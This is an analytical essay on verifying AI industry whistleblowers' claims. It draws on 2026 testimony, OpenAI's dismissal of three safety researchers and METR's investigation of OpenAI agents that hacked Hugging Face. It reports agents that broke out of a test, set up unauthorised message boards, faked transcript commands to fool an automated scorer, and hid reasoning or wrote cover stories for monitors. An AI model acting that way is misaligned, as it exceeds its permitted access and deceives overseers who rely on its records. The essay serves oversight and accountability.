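Coxon was somewhat more specific on 5 October, when he testified to the New York City Council. He came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video under subpoena. The council was weighing ten bills on AI, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Before the hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other insiders to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

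Coxon repeated his forecast that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He also told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). An investigator could test this claim about present conduct against the companies' records. Software teams usually log who approved each change and when, so the logs could show how often engineers approved long pieces of AI-written code within a minute or two.

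Part of what Turner told the council could probably be checked against records. He said he had tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. His email, the reviewers' comments and the signed contract should all have dates. Turner also put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, an estimate that records can't confirm.

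Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had reached the open internet. He had left the company about two years before the incident, so he was presumably relying on other people's accounts. OpenAI's own logs would be much better evidence.

Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to estimate the worst-case risk, and none of them did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer flippant, but Dwyer hadn't dismissed the danger, which matters more for judging Coxon's testimony. The companies and their critics disagreed mainly about whether the companies could be trusted to deal with the danger.

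### More than two dozen sources

In late November a much larger group of insiders made related claims anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

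Two dozen people are enough to show that such a debate was happening, even if several of them had talked to each other. The companies' replies are also consistent with this. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In these replies, neither spokesperson denied that employees were worried.

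The number of sources is less useful for estimating how many employees share the worry. A reporter looking for worried people will find some, just as an insider looking for alarming studies will find some, and some of Mills's sources were from outside the companies. A staff survey would be better evidence.

Her sources also said that in tests, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Records can settle whether this happened, because the tests would have produced transcripts. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen a transcript and how many had heard about one from a colleague. The article cites public evidence of what unreleased models can do, including Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The proof shows how capable such a model is, but not whether it deceives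 the people testing it.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is another forecast, and if twenty more people repeated it, that would mostly show that the opinion is common in the field.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signatures are easier to count than anonymous sources, and these are good evidence of wide support for pacing AI development, but a person could sign without thinking that any particular model was too dangerous to release.

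### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the beginning of October 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published an open letter a week later. Both sides have described what happened, but neither has published the records that would show who is right.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Balesni was also working with other companies on keeping AI models "monitorable", which largely means ensuring that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

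In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI wrote of the three researchers it had fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish the policies or describe what any of the three had done.

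The researchers' account is much more detailed. The table sets out what they have said and which records could test it.

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the reason he says OpenAI gave him verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation | His messages to METR, the policies in force on those dates |
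| Wang | Access to an executive's email, the reason she says OpenAI gave her | She had permission for recruiting, later asked for the access to be removed, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to the IT department, access logs, her message to the executive |
| Balesni | Sharing material with people outside OpenAI | He kept his managers informed and took out sensitive details first | The material he shared, his messages to managers |

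The three also deny giving *The Information*, a technology news site, the material for a September article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their work on limiting such designs. That is a reasonable argument about motive, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their cause. OpenAI hasn't accused them of this leak in its published statements, so they seem to be responding to rumours among the staff.

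The two accounts agree on some facts, despite the angry tone of the dispute. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email, and the letter confirms that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers had permission. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the company was developing them "in real time". A dated copy of the policies would do much to settle this. The researchers write that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood, which leaves open the possibility that he broke one by mistake.

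OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The joint letter is more cautious and mostly warns that the dismissals will frighten other employees. OpenAI could have found real violations and also been glad to lose three people who talked a lot to outsiders. Evidence that the company had let other employees off for similar conduct, or that managers had complained about the three before the investigation began, would help show that safety work was the real reason.

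Neither side's failure to publish records is strong evidence against it. Companies often keep personnel matters private even when they have done nothing wrong. The researchers probably lost access to their messages when they lost their jobs, and Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. If he is right that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, he may have no letter to show. But the lack of published records matters more for OpenAI, because it holds most of the evidence and has made the more general accusation. It could release the policies without revealing anything about the three researchers.

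A reader can be confident that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of mishandling information, and that some of their work involved sharing information with outsiders. The published evidence doesn't establish whether they broke the rules or whether OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. The dispute is also weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's models are, since a company can treat its staff unfairly and still build a safe model, or treat them fairly and build a dangerous one.

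METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so at least one set of records is outside OpenAI's control. A lawsuit could bring out more records. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If his case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask for the emails in which his managers discussed dismissing him.

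## What evidence an AI insider could realistically take

AI companies record much of what their staff and models do. An employee could take out only a small part of these records, and some would be dangerous if other people obtained them. The table lists the main kinds of record. In it, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and a model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which are needed to run it. Access varies between companies, so the third column is only a rough guide.

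| Record | What it could prove | Who normally sees it | Harm of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and memos | Who knew of a problem, and when | Senders and recipients, sometimes a whole department | Usually small, mostly to colleagues' privacy |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and what the company believed about it | Security and safety staff, senior managers | Moderate, since they may describe security holes that are still open |
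| Safety test results | What a model could do, and which version staff tested | The testing team and whoever approves releases | Small for a score, severe for dangerous answers |
| Drafts of published safety reports | What the company removed or softened | Authors, reviewers, lawyers | Small to moderate |
| Logs of agents' actions and written reasoning | What the agents did, step by step | Engineers who run the agents, some monitoring staff | Moderate to severe, since they may contain working attacks or customers' data |
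| Training code | Which behaviour the company rewarded | Research teams | Serious, since it helps careless rivals catch up |
| Model weights | What the model can do | Very few people | Severe and permanent |

### Memos, logs and drafts

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why a short memo is often better evidence of what a company knew than gigabytes of logs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Someone who copied all the logs on 15 July could have proved what the agents did, but not that anyone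 at OpenAI knew about it.

A single sentence in a memo could prove who knew about a problem beforehand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers told the evaluation group that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. A June email in which a researcher warned a manager about either habit would show who knew before the attack. But a one-page memo is easier to forge than a thousand consistent transcripts, so a listener would want to find a second recipient or the company's own copy.

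Logs are also very hard to read. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to hand most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, such as leaving a lot of data out of an early chart. A reporter given the same files would probably do worse.

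An agent's log can be false even if nobody at the company has altered it. OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises, some accidentally impossible, and the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. They worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found faked commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The ones it found were all small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. Such a transcript is more like the train driver's report in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, which he made for a lawsuit, than a routine business record.

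The agents were more candid in their written reasoning, where many openly discussed how to fake their transcripts. They showed no interest in altering the reasoning itself. People seldom leave behind this kind of evidence about intent, but it concerns the agents' aims, not their managers'.

Incident reports are much shorter than logs and often name the people who received them. Their value depends on when and for whom the company wrote them. The technical report OpenAI published in August lists key technical events and includes a plan of action, but the company wrote it for outsiders after the incident had become public. An internal report from the week of 20 July would be better evidence of what managers first believed.

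Test results can settle narrow disputes. According to AIWI, some of the eight people who described OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025 said the company had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. A results file with the model's version and the date would confirm or refute this.

Drafts can show what a company left out of a published report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called that more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the public one would think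 the company was more certain than it was.

Changes between drafts are also normal, and a softer sentence may be more accurate. Reviewers' comments would help explain the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, criticised the same risk report and wrote that the decision to raise the risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The comments on the drafts would presumably show who had argued for what.

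Training code is of limited use as evidence. Axios reports that some of OpenAI's models received rewards after using unintended methods, and the code might show how this happened. But a reward that encourages cheating is usually a mistake, so the code couldn't show that anyone wanted the cheating or had noticed it. A message pointing out the mistake, followed by weeks without a fix, would be much stronger evidence.

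### Why weights and dangerous details should stay inside

A model's weights would prove very little about a cover-up, and releasing them could do enormous harm. Anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could never get every copy back. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and told METR that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Releasing those weights to prove that the model was dangerous would give strangers the system that had carried out the attack.

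A regulator can learn what a model is capable of by testing it on the company's own computers, so an insider doesn't need to take a copy. If a test finds that the model gives workable instructions for making a virus more contagious, the score, the date and the names of the people who saw the result show what the company knew. The instructions add almost nothing to that evidence and could help someone kill people. An insider can tell the regulator that the instructions exist and where the company keeps them.

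Weaknesses in a company's monitoring are a harder case. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic left some of these out of its public report so that they wouldn't end up in search indexes or training data, where a future model could read about them and might exploit them. This is a sensible reason not to publish the details, though secrecy also spares the company some embarrassment. The reason doesn't apply to a regulator who reads them in private.

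### What stands in the way

Most employees can open only the records their own work requires. Someone who hears at lunch about a failed test may have no lawful way to see the results. If she opens a file she has no right to see, she can lose legal protection she would otherwise have.

Companies also monitor their systems. Margaret Mitchell's script for retrieving her own notes set off an internal security system at Google, according to an account quoted in the Tech Worker Handbook.

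According to AIWI, a single anonymous source told *The Information* in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles, which it compared with internal communications to find out who had access to the leaked information. This method identifies people who could have leaked, so it may cast suspicion on colleagues who said nothing. Someone who took no files and only talked to a reporter could also be at risk.

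At a company with controls like these, an insider's lack of documents is almost no evidence of whether she is honest, just as it was at the locked-down car-seat company.

### What an insider can offer without taking anything

She can start by writing a dated statement that separates what she saw, what others told her and what she inferred. She can sign it under penalty of perjury and leave it with a lawyer. The Tech Worker Handbook quotes the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman as saying that notes an insider makes at her lawyer's direction are arguably protected. The statement proves that she was giving this account on that date. If she describes an incident in June and the company admits it in September, she can't have got the story from the news. But the date doesn't show that her account is true, and the company's lawyers can quote any careless error in it for years.

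The statement becomes much more useful if it includes pointers to records. A good pointer gives the record's name or number, the system that holds it, its approximate date, who received it and what it contains. During METR's work at OpenAI, the company first gave investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set. An insider who knew about the message board could have told the investigators what to search for at the start.

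A pointer to a record is useful only if someone with power acts on it before the record disappears. An authority can ask a company to preserve records long before the authority is ready to demand them. After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. Some records may already be gone. Many of the transcripts METR received were missing small parts, often because the agents' computing environments had been automatically reset.

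Colleagues can corroborate an insider's account if each describes what they know before hearing it. Investigators can then compare details the witnesses had no reason to coordinate, such as who was in the room. This works less well in AI companies than the number of employees suggests. If only four people saw a test result, they have probably discussed it, and the company will quickly guess who has talked. Outsiders can sometimes help instead. AIWI reports that METR, an external partner of OpenAI, corroborated what the eight people said about shorter tests.

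If the problem is how a released model behaves, the public may not need to trust anyone, because the insider can describe the request that triggers the behaviour and others can try it. Models don't always give the same answer, so one failed attempt proves little. If a behaviour appears in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester needs about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Reproducing the behaviour proves that the model behaves this way now, but it doesn't show that the company knew unless the insider can also point to an internal test that found it before release.

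A company can change a released model overnight, so testers should date and save their results. Some behaviours are too dangerous to demonstrate in public, and an insider should describe those only to an authority that can test them safely. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, which were the subject of the most alarming claims of late 2026. Even with access, a tester could hardly recreate the Hugging Face attack from a prompt, because about 700 agents took part in it over several days.

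An insider who isn't ready to report can leave her statement with a lawyer, which preserves her account if she loses access to her notes or changes her mind about speaking. Information held by a lawyer may also be protected from search and seizure, according to a whistleblowing guide quoted in the Tech Worker Handbook. But giving a lawyer unlawfully copied documents doesn't make the copying lawful. Inman also warns insiders not to give their lawyers papers that the company may claim as privileged, because the lawyers might then have to withdraw from the case.

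In an escrow, each insider deposits a sealed report with an independent body, which opens the reports only when a set number of people have described the same problem. Callisto, an American non-profit, has used a matching system like this for survivors of sexual assault. An escrow suits people who would speak if they knew they weren't alone. The accounts also corroborate each other fairly well, because each person writes without seeing the others' reports, though two friends could still agree on a story beforehand.

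An escrow may never open if few people know the secret. Suppose that each colleague who knows about an incident has a 10 per cent chance of depositing a report, independently of the others. The chance that at least one joins the first insider is about 61 per cent if nine colleagues know, but only 19 per cent if two do. Two people may also describe the same event so differently that the system doesn't match their reports. A court could also order the operator to hand over the reports early. Waiting for a match makes an escrow a poor choice if people are in danger now.

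### Outside evaluators as a lawful route to the records

An evaluator can read records that an employee would risk her job by copying. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Its work later in 2026 shows how much this kind of review depends on the terms of access.

At OpenAI, the three investigators spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request more data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents weren't supposed to have.

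The investigators could also check whether OpenAI's selection of transcripts had misled them. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Readers of a leak can rarely make such a check. Those who read Frances Haugen's documents, for example, couldn't sample the files she left behind.

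OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, although its own staff had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May and kept breaking into the company's systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to one of its systems on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. More importantly, the seven agreed questions were all about the agents and the test they were taking, and none asked which managers had known of earlier warnings. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it could not support or refute an allegation that people at OpenAI had covered something up.

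OpenAI could also redact any non-public information in the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that the report discloses every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

The October review of Anthropic's risk report relied on much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public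 evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. That makes the criticism more believable, as does the fact that the reviewers had little to gain by offending their host. Praise deserves less trust when the company can veto publication, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews it would have blocked. The public still can't see the examples and has only the reviewers' word for what was in them, so the review is testimony about records, given by people who have read them and have no obvious grudge.

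METR got much better access for a later project at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of this work, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

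In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. But METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. A regulator with the power to demand records could use that table almost as a list of what to request.

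Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent on these terms. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties are a good reason to discount METR's reassurances, but not its criticisms, which go against the bias that such ties would create.

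A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that US transport crash investigators have, or lawmakers to require it after serious incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), makes a similar argument from OpenAI's record. It says OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. All three authors work with AI insiders or have been insiders themselves, so they aren't neutral, but the dates are easy to check.

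METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a company routinely logged every incident, an insider could use a missing entry as evidence.

An employee still can't assume that she may tell an evaluator whatever she likes. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and in an open letter he and his colleagues ask the company to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. California's SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely disclose a danger. Until the rules are clearer, she would be safer taking her concerns to the attorney general and naming the evaluator as someone who may hold copies.

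### A concealed incident, from start to finish

Suppose an engineer called Ruth works on the safety incident team of a Californian AI company. At 2.40 one Saturday morning in March, she gets an alert that agents running on an unreleased model have escaped from a hacking test. She stops the test. On Monday she reads in incident report 212 that the agents copied patient records from a Danish software firm and left behind a folder with an odd name. Eight people received the report. On Thursday her manager tells her that the executives have decided not to inform the firm.

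Five weeks later nobody has told them. The Danish firm knows that someone broke in, but believes it was a criminal gang.

Ruth saw the alert and read the report. She heard about the executives' decision second-hand. Her belief that the model would do the same again is a forecast. She copies nothing and goes to a lawyer, who says SB 53 probably covers her because her job is to deal with critical safety incidents. Her statement gives the time of the attack, the folder name, the report number, the eight recipients and the system that stores the transcripts. She adds that the company deletes transcripts after 90 days.

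Ruth's lawyer sends her statement to California's attorney general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attorney general's staff start with a 5 per cent probability that the company's agents attacked the Danish firm, and give the statement a likelihood ratio of 8. The probability rises to about 30 per cent. That is far too low to justify a penalty, but high enough to justify ordering the company to preserve its records, which costs little and can't wait because of the 90-day limit.

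The best corroboration is in Denmark, where the company can't alter it. The attorney general's staff ask the Danish authorities for the firm's server logs without telling them what Ruth said. The logs show the intrusion at the minute she gave and a folder with the name she remembered, neither of which has been public. The chance of such a match might be 80 per cent if she is telling the truth, allowing for gaps in the logs, and might be 4 per cent if she isn't, since she could have learned the details from someone else. The match is therefore 20 times as likely if she is telling the truth, which raises the probability that she is to about 89 per cent.

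This shows fairly convincingly that the company's agents did it, but not what the executives knew. So the investigators choose another recipient of report 212 themselves and interview him before he has spoken to Ruth. He describes the same report, but says the executives were waiting for legal advice and had not decided to stay silent. His account supports hers on what the company knew but weakens it on intent.

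The attorney general then subpoenas report 212, the emails about it and the transcripts. The report's date and list of recipients show who received the information and when. An email saying "we don't tell the Danes" would prove the decision not to tell them, while one asking a lawyer about notification deadlines would support the colleague's version, at least for the first week or two. If the company produces reports 211 and 213 but denies that 212 existed, it will have to explain the gap to investigators who have heard two people describe the missing report.

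Some of the other methods would not have worked for Ruth. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the behaviour, because the company never released the model. An escrow might have held her disclosure for months while the transcripts disappeared. An evaluator might have found the incident, but if the company had invited one to examine only tests from April onwards, it could have written an honest report that missed the incident.

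The Danish government can't easily compel a Californian company to hand over records, and American trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, not foreign ones. It would be safer for Ruth if the attorney general passed on her information. The Danes should still ask to question her through her lawyer, because a summary from a friendly government can hide weaknesses in a source's account. American officials relied on Curveball for years without interviewing him.

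But Denmark has the firm's own logs, so it doesn't have to take anyone's word for the central fact. If Ruth's details match the logs, the Danish police have good reason to stop looking for a gang and start asking about the company. Before accusing the company's executives of a cover-up, the government would want to see report 212.

A government with no victim on its territory would have much less evidence. If the agents had never left the company's computers and had only deceived the staff who monitored them, no outside firm would hold any logs. The case would begin with Ruth's testimony, perhaps supported by a colleague's. That could justify demanding the transcripts. Someone independent would have to test the model inside the company to learn whether it would deceive its monitors again.
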